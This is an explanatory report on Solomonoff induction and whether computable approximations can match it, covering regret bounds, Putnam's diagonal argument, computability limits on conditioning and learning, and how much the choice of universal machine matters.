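# Can a computable approximation to ideal induction be as good as the ideal, and why does it matter for AI?

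## What is the ideal method of induction, and what does approximating it mean?

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting how a sequence will continue from the part seen so far. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. The method treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the data was generated, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and shifts weight toward programs whose output fits the data. If a computer could have generated the data, possibly using coin flips, the method's predictions converge to the right ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write that it "arguably solves the induction problem", the philosophical problem of what justifies inferences from the observed to the unobserved.

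No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff knew this but was not much troubled by it. In a 2009 abstract, reprinted on his website under *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he claimed that the incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Such confidence usually rests on the assumption that a computable approximation is good enough. Whether that is true now matters to AI researchers. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks on the output of random programs to try to approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, cites six recent papers that use the method to try to understand deep learning.

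Judging the reply takes an exact statement of what the ideal achieves. The mathematics is shorter than its reputation suggests.

### Predicting one bit at a time

Bits, each a 0 or a 1, arrive one after another. A predictor is a rule that assigns probabilities to the two possible values of the next bit, given any finite history of earlier bits. Considering only bits loses little generality, since text, images and measurements can all be encoded in binary.

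The environment is the process that generates the sequence. It may be deterministic, like a program that prints the binary digits of pi, or random, like a bent coin. Formally, it is a probability measure μ, a function that gives each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. Since either 0 or 1 must follow x, μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1), and the probability that 1 comes next is μ(x1)/μ(x). Any such μ is therefore also a predictor, so a hypothesis can be treated as either a theory about the source or a forecasting rule.

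The standard penalty for a forecast is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, 1 gives zero, and 0 gives an infinite loss. Because probabilities multiply along a sequence, their logarithms add, so the total log loss of a predictor μ on a sequence x is −log μ(x). A predictor's regret against a rival is its total loss minus the rival's on the same sequence, so negative regret means the predictor did better.

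### Averaging over hypotheses

Suppose someone has a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and no idea which is right. A Bayesian mixture gives each one a positive prior weight w(i), with the weights summing to at most 1, and averages:

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

The mixture's probability for a next bit of 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). An equivalent method that is easier to follow by hand is to average the hypotheses' predictions using their current weights. When the bit arrives, we multiply each weight by the probability its hypothesis assigned to that bit, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

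Suppose there are three hypotheses about what generates a sequence of 1s and 0s. A is a fair coin, B is a coin that comes up 1 with probability 3/4, and C is a deterministic rule that alternates 1 and 0, starting with 1. Their prior weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the observed sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0.

Before the first bit, the mixture's probability for 1 is (1/2)(1/2) + (1/4)(3/4) + (1/4)(1) = 11/16. The first bit is 1, so we multiply each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to 1, which gives 4/16, 3/16 and 4/16. We then divide by their sum, 11/16, to get the new weights 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. The other three steps work the same way.

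| Bit observed | Mixture's probability for it | Log loss (bits) | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 11/16 | 0.541 | 4/11 | 3/11 | 4/11 |
| 0 | 27/44 | 0.705 | 8/27 | 3/27 | 16/27 |
| 1 | 89/108 | 0.279 | 16/89 | 9/89 | 64/89 |
| 0 | 297/356 | 0.261 | 32/297 | 9/297 | 256/297 |

After four bits, C holds about 86% of the weight. But a fifth bit of 0 would contradict strict alternation, so C's weight would drop to zero and no later data could raise it.

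The mixture's total log loss is 1.786 bits. A's total is 4 bits, B's is about 4.83, and C's is 0. So the mixture beat A and B and trailed C by 1.786 bits. C's prior weight was 1/4, and −log(1/4) is 2. That the regret came out below 2 is no accident, because a general bound holds:

*On every finite sequence, the mixture's regret against hypothesis i is at most −log w(i).*

The proof starts from the fact that ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(i)μᵢ(x). So ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x), an inequality called dominance. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives −log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log w(i), where the left side is the mixture's total log loss and −log μᵢ(x) is the hypothesis's. Nearly all of the ideal's good properties follow from dominance.

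The bound holds for any sequence, even one in which an adversary picks each bit to make the mixture predict badly. It also doesn't depend on the sequence's length. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the mixture's regret relative to it is at most ten bits, whether over a hundred observations or a trillion, so the regret per observation shrinks toward zero.

The bound compares the mixture only with hypotheses on the list, so the mixture may predict badly if all of them do. The bound also limits only a running total, so it doesn't guarantee that each late prediction is right. Sterkenburg points out that the mixture need not converge to the correct bits of a sequence even when some hypothesis on the list does.

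### When the mixture converges to the truth

A second theorem does concern convergence, but it assumes that the true environment μ is on the list with positive weight. If so, then with probability 1 the mixture's probabilities for the next bit converge to μ's. Statisticians call this Bayesian consistency. A predictor is reliable for a class of environments if it has this property in every environment in the class.

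"With probability 1" means probability according to μ, so there can be freak sequences on which convergence fails, but μ almost never produces one.

The theorem follows from a 1962 result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about two forecasters who start with different beliefs and watch the same data. If the first gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the second, then the second is certain that their forecasts of the entire future, not just the next observation, will merge. A mixture meets this condition for every hypothesis on its list because it dominates each one.

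The condition is easy to violate without noticing. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, gives an example with two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out believing that the coin mostly lands tails and the other that it mostly lands heads, and each has a smooth spread of belief over all possible biases. The long-run frequency of heads is certain to be exactly 0.65, but both observers give that event probability zero, because a smooth spread puts no weight on any single value. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem therefore does not cover this case. A different theorem shows that the observers' forecasts still converge, though slowly. In a simulated run, the distance between their forecasts of the future, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.99 at the start to 0.23 after 600 tosses. In worse cases, where the two sets of beliefs do not overlap at all,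 the distance can stay at 1 forever.

A mixture over a countable list avoids the problem with continuous priors, since every item has a positive weight. It still makes the large assumption that the truth is on the list, and the natural remedy is to make the list very long.

### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's list contains everything a computer could generate. An infinite list needs weights that sum to at most 1, and he based these on program length.

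We choose a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer given a description of it. We write its programs in a code where no program is the beginning of another. If we flip a fair coin forever, the chance that the flips begin with a particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ. The flips cannot begin with two different programs, so the chances for all programs add up to at most 1. This fact, called Kraft's inequality, makes 2⁻ⁿ a legitimate weight for an n-bit program.

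The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating bits have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the sequence itself will reproduce it. The universal prior gives each hypothesis μ a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Solomonoff induction, which this report calls the ideal, is prediction by the Bayesian mixture with these weights.

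Complexity depends on the machine, as the length of a program depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. A new machine can run an old machine's programs with an interpreter placed in front of them. If the interpreter is c bits long, an object's complexity on the new machine can exceed its complexity on the old one by at most c, and c is the same for every object. The constant may still be large enough to change the predictions on any particular sequence. The memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* credits Solomonoff with both the concept and the theorem, which he needed only as tools for building his prior. Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the concept independently, and it came to be named after Kolmogorov.

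With the universal prior, the −log w(i) term in the regret bound equals, up to a constant, the complexity of predictor i, which is the length of its shortest program. So on every sequence, however long, the ideal predictor's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most that predictor's complexity plus a constant.

The same inequality gives rates of convergence. Suppose that the environment is deterministic and has a program of k bits. The program incurs no loss, so the ideal's total log loss is at most about k bits. Each time the ideal gives the correct bit a probability below 1/2, it loses more than one bit, so it can favor the wrong bit only about k times over an infinite sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state a finer result, that the probabilities the ideal gives to wrong bits sum to at most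 k ln 2 plus a constant. For a program of 1,000 bits, this bound is about 693 plus the constant.

A similar bound holds when the environment is random. It limits the total KL divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another generates the data. For the ideal, this total is at most about K(μ) bits, where μ is the distribution that generates the data. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), a survey, stresses that the total is useful because it splits exactly into a sum of errors, one for each prediction. Since the sum is finite even over infinitely many predictions, most of the errors must be close to zero. If the generator is k bits long, the expected sum of squared differences between the ideal's probability for a 1 and the true probability is at most (k/2) ln 2 plus a constant. For a generator of 1,000 bits, the first term is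 about 347.

The finite bound on total error does not determine when the errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, state that for deterministic sequences the error is below 1/n for all but a vanishing fraction of the predictions, where n is the number of bits so far. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, infers from the finite total that individual errors must shrink faster than 1/n. This is slightly too strong, since a finite sum can include occasional large terms at ever rarer intervals. Solomonoff also gives a good example of such exceptions. If a predictor is asked many questions about algebra until its errors are tiny, and the questions then switch to linguistics, the errors grow again. This is consistent with the bound, because a source that can answer questions in both subjects has a longer description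 than one that can answer only algebra questions, so the bound was looser from the start.

### Why some of the probability goes missing

To compute with a mixture, a program must be able to list the measures in it. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that no program can do this for the class of all computable probability measures. It would have to exclude every candidate that runs forever on some input, and no general procedure can tell whether a program will run forever or is just slow.

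The solution is to include programs that get stuck. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed random bits produces output beginning with x. It equals the sum of 2^(-length) over every input that makes the machine print x but would not do so without its last bit. Some inputs make the machine print x and then compute forever without printing anything more. They count toward M(x) but toward neither M(x0) nor M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). For example, after some history the next bit might have a 0.6 probability of being 0 and a 0.3 probability of being 1, leaving a 0.1 probability that nothing more appears. A function whose probabilities can fall short in this way is called a semimeasure.

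Defining M through random programs and defining it through weighted hypotheses give the same class of functions. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that the functions M obtained from the various universal machines are exactly the Bayesian mixtures, with computable weights, over this widened class of leaky hypotheses.

Solomonoff repairs the leak by dividing both next-bit probabilities by their sum. Leike and Hutter note that this rescaled version of M is nowhere smaller than M, so it keeps dominance and predicts just as well. Sterkenburg regards leaky hypotheses mainly as a formal device for obtaining a class of hypotheses that contains its own mixture, and doubts that anyone would otherwise use them to define what counts as a possible prediction method.

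### Three grades of computability

The ideal is incomputable, but some incomputable quantities are further out of reach than others.

A number is computable if a program can calculate it to any requested accuracy and always finishes. Pi and the square root of 2 are computable.

A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a series of estimates that never decrease and approach the number from below. The program need not indicate how close each estimate is. M(x) is lower semicomputable because a program can run all programs side by side, a few steps each in turn, and add 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one of them prints x. The total approaches M(x). If it has not changed for a year, there may be nothing left to add, or a short program may be about to print x and add a large amount.

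A number is limit-computable if a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on it, though they may move away from it first. The ideal's predictions are limit-computable. The probability of a 1 after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) rise at different rates, so the estimate of the ratio can go up or down. Suppose the running totals are 0.008 for x1 and 0.010 for x, which makes the estimate 0.8. Then several programs that print x followed by a 0 finish, the total for x rises to 0.020, and the estimate falls to 0.4. Later the totals might reach 0.032 and 0.040, which brings the estimate back to 0.8. Rescaling the probabilities does not prevent these reversals.

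Leike and Hutter describe a program of this sort as an anytime algorithm: one can stop it whenever one likes and read off a provisional answer, which will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough. Nobody can know whether it has. They treat limit-computability as the minimum for any theoretical ideal, on the grounds that an ordinary computer cannot even approach anything beyond it. Sterkenburg draws a gloomier moral from the same definition, since a later estimate need not be better than an earlier one. (A short argument by Hilary Putnam shows that no cleverer algorithm could move the ideal's predictions up to the computable grade.)

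### What people do instead

An approximation usually caps the length of the programs and how long they run. Grau-Moya and colleagues define one that uses only programs of at most L bits, stops each after s steps, and ignores output beyond n symbols. It then computes the same sum as for M(x) over the remaining programs. This takes a finite amount of work. With L = 20, there are about two million bit strings to try, and each runs for at most s steps. As all three caps grow without limit, the capped value for any given string rises to M(x).

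The regret bound still holds for programs within the caps. If a 15-bit program prints the observed sequence within s steps, it contributes 2⁻¹⁵ to the sum, so the total log loss is at most 15 bits. A 21-bit program, or a 15-bit program that needs s + 1 steps, contributes nothing, so the bound does not limit the loss on the sequence it would have predicted. Using these caps therefore means assuming that short, fast programs can produce the world's patterns.

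Since one cannot sum infinitely many terms, Solomonoff advised keeping a finite number with large weights. It is impossible to know whether a given term has the largest weight, so the best one can do is look for the set with the largest total weight in the time available. Other schemes change the weights or the list of hypotheses. The Speed Prior favours both short programs and fast ones. Context tree weighting efficiently computes a weighted average of predictions from a restricted class of hypotheses, in which the next bit depends only on a limited number of recent bits.

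### Four things that "as good as the ideal" could mean

The claim that a computable approximation is as good as the ideal could mean any of four things, some harder to establish than others.

The claim might be about reliability. The ideal converges to the true probabilities, with probability 1, in every computable environment. An equally reliable approximation would too, though it might take longer.

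An approximation might count as being as good as the ideal if it is optimal in the same sense. For each computable rival, there is a constant that the ideal's regret relative to that rival never exceeds, on any sequence. Such an approximation would also have a constant for each rival, though possibly a larger one. This guarantee is about performance relative to computable rivals, and it holds even if nature is not computable.

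The claim might also be only that the approximation is nearly as accurate over the finite number of predictions anyone will need, whether a million or a trillion. Whether this is true depends on how the two are compared. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study predictors with a small KL divergence from the mixture, and find that the gap can be small on average but large in an environment with little prior weight.

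A predictor can be accurate over a finite run without being reliable or optimal, and it can be reliable and optimal without being accurate over that run. There are only finitely many histories of up to a million bits, so in principle a finite table could hold the ideal's prediction for each of them, rounded to a hundred decimal places. A predictor that reads from this table for the first million bits and answers 1/2 forever after is computable, because any finite table is. It matches the ideal almost exactly over those million bits, but it is neither reliable nor optimal beyond them. Nobody could draw up the table, or recognise the right one if they saw it. A second predictor could answer 1/2 for the first million bits and only then start to follow the ideal. It would be as reliable as the ideal, and also optimal, with constants larger by a million bits, but its forecasts would be useless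 for the first million bits.

The fourth possible claim is that the approximation is as well justified as the ideal, so that any reason to trust the ideal is also a reason to trust its computable approximation. Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that looks for norms of rationality that limited minds cannot satisfy but might approximate. The ideal is justified by theorems about its reliability in all computable environments and its optimality relative to all computable rivals. An approximation could have an excellent record of prediction without satisfying either theorem, and we would then need some other reason to expect that record to continue.

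## Why can no computable method do all that the ideal does?

No computable predictor is reliable in every computable environment, and none is optimal relative to every computable rival. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the argument for this in 1963, a year before Solomonoff published his method. Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who had spent two decades on an inductive logic, a system of rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap to be designing a universal learning machine and set out to prove that none could exist.

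### Putnam's two conditions

One of Carnap's proposals, the function c* described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, illustrates the project. Suppose that several objects each have some property (1) or lack it (0). The function gives every possible number of 1s the same initial probability and divides that probability equally among the arrangements with that number. For two objects, the counts 0, 1 and 2 get 1/3 each, so 11 has probability 1/3, while 10 and 01 have 1/6 each. The first object is therefore a 1 with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. If it is, the second is also a 1 with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. In general, after k 1s among n objects, the next is a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

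Putnam argued that an adequate method has to meet two conditions.

The first condition is that if the data follow a pattern a computer could generate, then after enough observations the method must always give the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Putnam argued that scientists would eventually notice any such pattern, so a method meant to capture their reasoning should learn to predict it.

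The second is that someone must be able to work out what the method predicts. Putnam asked for slightly less than full computability. He required only that, at any point in a computable pattern, one could calculate how many more conforming observations would be enough to push the probability above 1/2. Later writers usually require the predictor to be fully computable, which shortens the proof.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. The ideal meets the first, and Laplace's rule meets the second.

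### The diagonal argument

Take any computable predictor. We build a sequence to defeat it, one bit at a time:

1. Calculate the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, given the bits written so far.
2. If that probability is at most 1/2, write a 1. Otherwise write a 0.
3. Go back to step 1 with the longer history.

The predictor gave each bit we write a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least one bit per symbol. But the sequence is computable, since the three steps are a program for it. A rival that runs this program predicts every bit with certainty and has no loss. The predictor's regret against that rival grows without limit, so the predictor is not optimal. It also fails to converge to the truth in the environment that prints this sequence, so it is not reliable.

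Step 2 needs a small repair, which leaves the rest of the argument unchanged. If the predictor's probability is exactly 1/2, we may be unable to tell which side of 1/2 it falls on, however accurately we calculate it. So we calculate it to within 0.01 and use that estimate to choose the bit. The predictor then gives the bit we write a probability of at most 0.51, and loses at least 0.97 bits on it.

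The ideal would eventually do far better on the same sequence. The predictor's own program plus a few instructions can generate the sequence, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's program is 10,000 bits long, the ideal's total loss is at most about 10,000 bits plus a constant. After a million symbols, the predictor has lost more than 970,000 bits.

The same construction proves that the ideal is incomputable. If a program could calculate M, the universal mixture, it could also generate the sequence z that defeats M. Leike and Hutter point out that M's probability for the first t bits of z would then be at most 2⁻ᵗ. But z would be computable, so by dominance that probability could never fall below some fixed positive weight. If the weight were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the two bounds would contradict each other by bit 101.

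### The argument at work on Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule starts by giving a 1 the probability 1/2, so we write a 1. The rule then gives another 1 the probability 2/3, so we write a 0, which brings the probability of a 1 back to 1/2.

| Position | Rule's probability for 1 | Bit we write | Rule's probability for that bit | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.585 |
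| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1.322 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 1.222 |

The sequence is 101010…, one of the simplest possible patterns. After a thousand bits, the rule has lost about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 lost by predicting 1/2 every time. The rule correctly estimates that half the bits are 1s, but it uses only the number of 1s so far and ignores their order.

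Adding the missing pattern to the predictor doesn't solve the problem, because another sequence defeats the new predictor. Suppose we average Laplace's rule, half and half, with the hypothesis that the bits alternate starting with 1. The new predictor gives an initial 1 the probability (1/2)(1/2) + (1/2)(1) = 3/4. So we write a 0, which refutes the alternation hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. Continuing as before, we get 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the new predictor also loses at least one bit per symbol. We could add this sequence too, but a third would defeat the result. For each computable predictor there is a sequence that defeats it, though no single sequence defeats them all. A predictor would be safe only if it included every computable pattern, and no such predictor is computable.

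Carnap did not think Putnam's argument threatened his work, and Sterkenburg recounts two of his replies. First, his published systems assumed no order among the objects, so patterns in the order were outside their scope. Second, an inductive logic for ordered data need only consider laws of finite span, in which each bit depends on a fixed number of bits just before it. Putnam's example was a law about the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap said that no physicist would take such a law seriously. The second reply is reasonable, but it would not excuse Laplace's rule, which fails to learn strict alternation even though that law has a span of one. It also gives up the goal of a universal method, which cannot exclude some computable patterns in advance as not worth learning.

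### Would a method that isn't Bayesian do better?

Putnam believed that the fault lay in Carnap's use of probability functions, and that scientists already had a method that met both conditions. They propose hypotheses one after another, and at each moment they predict with the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If someone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, this hypothetico-deductive method will eventually predict with it and never switch to another. Checking proposals against data is also mechanical.

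In a 1994 reply that Sterkenburg relates, the philosophers Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour ask where the proposals come from. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. So if a program supplies the proposals, it leaves out some computable pattern, which the method will never learn. If human creativity supplies them, and somehow covers every computable pattern, the method depends on an incomputable source of ideas. In that case, they ask why Carnap's methods should not have access to the same source.

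They also offer Putnam a kinder reading, on which he was recommending a recipe for building methods, such that for every computable pattern, some computable method built to the recipe will learn it. They doubt that this saves his argument, because each method built to the recipe still misses some patterns, which was his complaint against Carnap. Sterkenburg adds that Bayesian mixtures also meet this looser standard, since one can always include the pattern in question in the mixture. Putnam's argument applies to any rule that turns past data into predictions, so it is no reason to prefer some other approach to a Bayesian one.

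### The attempted escape

Computer scientists had already found a way around a similar obstacle. Suppose a program f could run every computable function that always gives an answer, so that f(i, x) is the value of function number i at x. Define g(x) = f(x, x) + 1. Then g is also computable and always gives an answer, but for every i, it differs from function number i at the input i. So no such f can exist.

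Allowing functions that sometimes run forever avoids this problem. If function number i never finishes on input i, then g never finishes there either, so the two no longer disagree. Universal computers can exist because the class of programs includes ones that never finish on some inputs.

Levin did the same with probabilities by widening the class of hypotheses from computable measures to lower semicomputable semimeasures, the leaky hypotheses that a program can only approach from below. M belongs to this wider class and dominates every other member. In this setting, there does seem to be a universal method in the same class as its rivals.

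We predict with ratios of M's values rather than with M itself. This distinction doesn't matter for a computable measure, but estimates of M's ratios can fall as well as rise, so we can't infer anything about M's predictions from its membership in the class.

Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approach all the ideal's predictions from below. Their proof uses an earlier result that there is an infinite sequence in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, yet the ideal's probability for the copied bit keeps dropping below some fixed number less than 1. If a program could approach the ideal's predictions from below, we could build a hybrid that uses those predictions for the odd-numbered bits and is certain of every copy. The hybrid would be lower semicomputable, so the ideal would have to dominate it, meaning that the ideal's probability could never fall below some fixed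 positive fraction of the hybrid's. But on this sequence, the ratio of the ideal's probability to the hybrid's is the product of the ideal's probabilities for the copies, which shrinks to zero.

Sterkenburg has a shorter proof, close to Putnam's original. Suppose again that a program could approach the predictions from below. As soon as one of its estimates passes 1/2, we know the true value is above 1/2. So we look through the histories 1, 11, 111 and so on, running all the estimates side by side, until we find one after which the ideal gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. The search must succeed, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the ideal learns it. We write down that history and add a 0. Then we look for a run of 1s after the 0 that has the same effect, add another 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the ideal gives each of its infinitely many 0s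 a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the theorem that the ideal converges on every computable sequence.

The proof works because an estimate from below can never be too high. The proof still allows the ideal's predictions to be limit-computable, because a limit-computable estimate can rise above 1/2 and later fall back below it.

If we count every limit-computable predictor as a possible method, the ideal is not optimal. A halting oracle is a device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever finish. A computer with one can calculate limit-computable numbers to any accuracy, so it can carry out Putnam's three steps against the ideal. The sequence it writes is limit-computable, so some limit-computable predictor gets every bit right, while the ideal's regret against that predictor grows forever. A predictor that could match all limit-computable rivals would need a stronger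 oracle, and then the same argument applies one level up. Sterkenburg notes that this happens at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard ranking of incomputable problems by difficulty. Work on reflective oracles avoids this regress only by changing the standard by which predictors are judged.

Removing the leaky hypotheses by discarding the contribution of every program that eventually stops printing makes the mixture harder to compute. It requires knowing which programs print forever, and Leike and Hutter show that, for some universal machines, the remaining mixture is not even limit-computable.

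### When to stop calculating

A program can produce estimates that converge to the ideal's predictions. But a forecaster has to announce a probability before the next bit arrives, so she must stop the program and use whatever estimate it has reached.

Suppose that she follows an explicit rule, such as stopping once the estimate has moved by less than 0.01 over the last million steps. The estimating program and the stopping rule together are a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to them. An adversary can run the same program, stop where she would stop, read off the estimate and write the less probable bit. A more patient rule only makes the adversary wait longer. If her decisions follow no computable rule, then she is doing something that no program can do. Sterkenburg concludes that in neither case does limit-computability put the ideal's universality within reach. (Neth uses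 the same loss of reliability to pose a dilemma about whether different approximations ever agree.)

Tossing coins to decide when to stop doesn't help the forecaster. If she still stops with probability 1, a program can calculate the average probability she would announce for each bit, and the adversary can choose the bit with the lower average. Her expected loss is still at least about one bit per symbol, because the average loss of several forecasts is never less than the loss of the average forecast.

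Only programs that exceed a capped approximation's limits on length or running time can print the sequence that defeats it. An example is the scheme that Grau-Moya and colleagues define, with programs of at most 20 bits that run for at most s steps. Along the sequence that defeats this scheme, the capped sum at least halves with each bit, so after 21 bits it is at most 2⁻²¹. Any program within the limits that printed those 21 bits would contribute at least 2⁻²⁰ to the sum by itself, so no such program exists.

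That makes the defeat seem less alarming to anyone who already accepts the assumption behind the caps. But the ideal was supposed to assume only that the environment is computable.

### Is the ideal the best available compromise?

A defender might accept this and reply that the ideal comes as close as anything can to meeting both conditions. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka observed in 1965 that any optimal strategy must be incomputable, so it seems unfair to hold incomputability against the ideal. Its predictions are limit-computable, which is only a little beyond what a computer can do, and its list of hypotheses extends only somewhat beyond the computable ones.

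Sterkenburg answers that one could as easily say the ideal fails both conditions, because it is not computable and it covers more hypotheses than required. If both conditions are really requirements, there is no universal method. He adds that someone who gives up on computability has a simpler choice, the mixture of only the computable measures. That mixture leaks no probability, and it rests on the more natural assumption that a computable process generates the data.

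This answer seems hard to resist if the claim is that Solomonoff found a universal method of prediction. It has less force against someone who thinks the methods people use must be computable but the standard for judging them need not be.

### Updating on an exact measurement

Ideal induction can be incomputable even with a much smaller list of hypotheses than Solomonoff's, so the enormous size of his list does not explain the whole difficulty.

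A Bayesian statistician starts with a joint distribution, which gives probabilities for hypotheses and data together. She then conditions on the data she observed to get the probabilities of the hypotheses given that data. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) prove in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that for some computable joint distributions, no computer can carry out the second step.

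Their construction builds the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of telling which programs eventually finish, into the digits of a real number. In a simplified version, a computer picks a program at random, choosing program n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. It then generates a number x between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, by tossing a fair coin. But if program n finishes at exactly step k, digit k comes from a bent coin that gives a 1 with probability 1/3. The computer can do this easily because it only has to run program n for k steps to produce digit k.

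Now suppose we learn x exactly and want the probability of each n. If program n never finishes, all the digits came from the fair coin. If it finishes at step k, then digit k multiplies n's weight, relative to the fair-coin case, by 4/3 if the digit is 0 and by 2/3 if it is 1. So anyone who could calculate the updated probabilities accurately could tell whether program n ever finishes by comparing it with a program known to run forever.

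This problem differs from the ideal's because, as Ackerman and colleagues point out, universal priors are not computable, whereas their joint distribution is. Predicting bits with a computable measure avoids the problem, since conditioning on a finite history only requires dividing one probability by another. The problem arises from knowing a continuous quantity to infinitely many digits. Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning becomes computable if the measurement includes independent noise with a bounded, computable density. In the example, noise blurs the distant digits, which are the only ones that slow programs affect. Since real instruments are noisy, the impossibility theorem is more of an obstacle to general-purpose inference software than to a scientist with a particular measurement.

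### Learning from a small class of hypotheses

Statistical learning theory has an example with an even smaller set of hypotheses. A learner sees randomly drawn numbers, each labelled 0 or 1, and must produce a rule for labelling further numbers from the same source. A class of hypotheses is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learner, given a large enough sample, will very probably make only slightly more errors than the best hypothesis in the class. The same sample size must work for every source. By a classic theorem, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of numbers that the class can label in every possible way.

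The theorem allows the learner to be any mathematical function. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues asked what happens if the learner has to be a program. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, proved their conjecture that no program can learn one particular class, even if the program may output rules from outside the class. Hypothesis s in this class labels x as 1 if program x, run on its own number, finishes within s steps, and as 0 otherwise. Yet every hypothesis in the class is easy to compute, and the VC dimension is only 1, because raising s turns 0s into 1s in a fixed order, so for any two programs the class cannot produce both the labelings 10 and 01.

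The proof is another diagonal argument. Given a computable learner, Sterkenburg constructs a program B that takes any sufficiently large group of numbers and finds a labelling that no hypothesis in the class produces. He then builds a group of programs that can refer to their own numbers. Each one runs B on the whole group, finishes if B labels it 1, and runs forever if B labels it 0. For large enough s, hypothesis s gives the group the same labels as B, which contradicts the claim that no hypothesis produces them.

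A program can learn this class if one of the hypotheses is guaranteed to fit the data perfectly. It goes through them until it finds one that fits the sample. Without the guarantee, the search may never end, and the program cannot determine whether a perfect fit lies further down the list or does not exist. The forecaster has much the same difficulty in deciding when to stop.

*Find a witness or shatter* (2023) gives an exact test for when a program can learn a class, if it may output rules from outside the class. A class passes if there are a number d and a program that, given any d + 1 numbers, finds a labelling of them that no hypothesis in the class produces. Many familiar classes pass, including the intervals, which are hypotheses that label everything between two endpoints 1 and everything else 0. Given any three numbers in increasing order, the program can label them 1, 0, 1, since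 no interval contains the outer two without the middle one.

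## Do different approximations end up agreeing?

There are infinitely many versions of the ideal. The length of the shortest program depends on the universal machine that runs it, so each machine has its own universal prior, and the theorems about reliability and optimality hold for all of them. Critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary. The standard reply is that different universal priors make the same predictions once there is enough data. This is true of the exact ideal, with qualifications, but computable approximations can disagree forever.

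### How much the machine can matter

Given any universal machine U, we can build a second machine V that reads the first bit of its program. If that bit is 0, V runs the rest of the program on U. If it is 1, V prints a thousand 0s and then 1s forever. V can do everything U can with a program one bit longer, so V is universal too.

Suppose U's prior gives a thousand 0s a probability of 1/100, nearly all of it from programs that go on printing 0s. After a thousand 0s, U's prior then predicts another 0 with near certainty. But V's special program has a weight of 1/2, while the programs taken from U that still fit the data have a combined weight of only about 1/200. So V's prior predicts that the next bit will be 1 with 99% probability.

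The gap can be much larger. If V's special program prints the results of a million coin flips instead, V's prior gives those results a probability of at least 1/2, while U's gives them around 2^(−1,000,000). Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between two universal priors on a given sequence can be any size.

V is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, and the puzzle is why we should expect the next one to be green rather than blue. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the universal prior can't justify this expectation on the grounds that "all green" is the simpler hypothesis, because on some universal machines the grue-like hypothesis has the shorter program.

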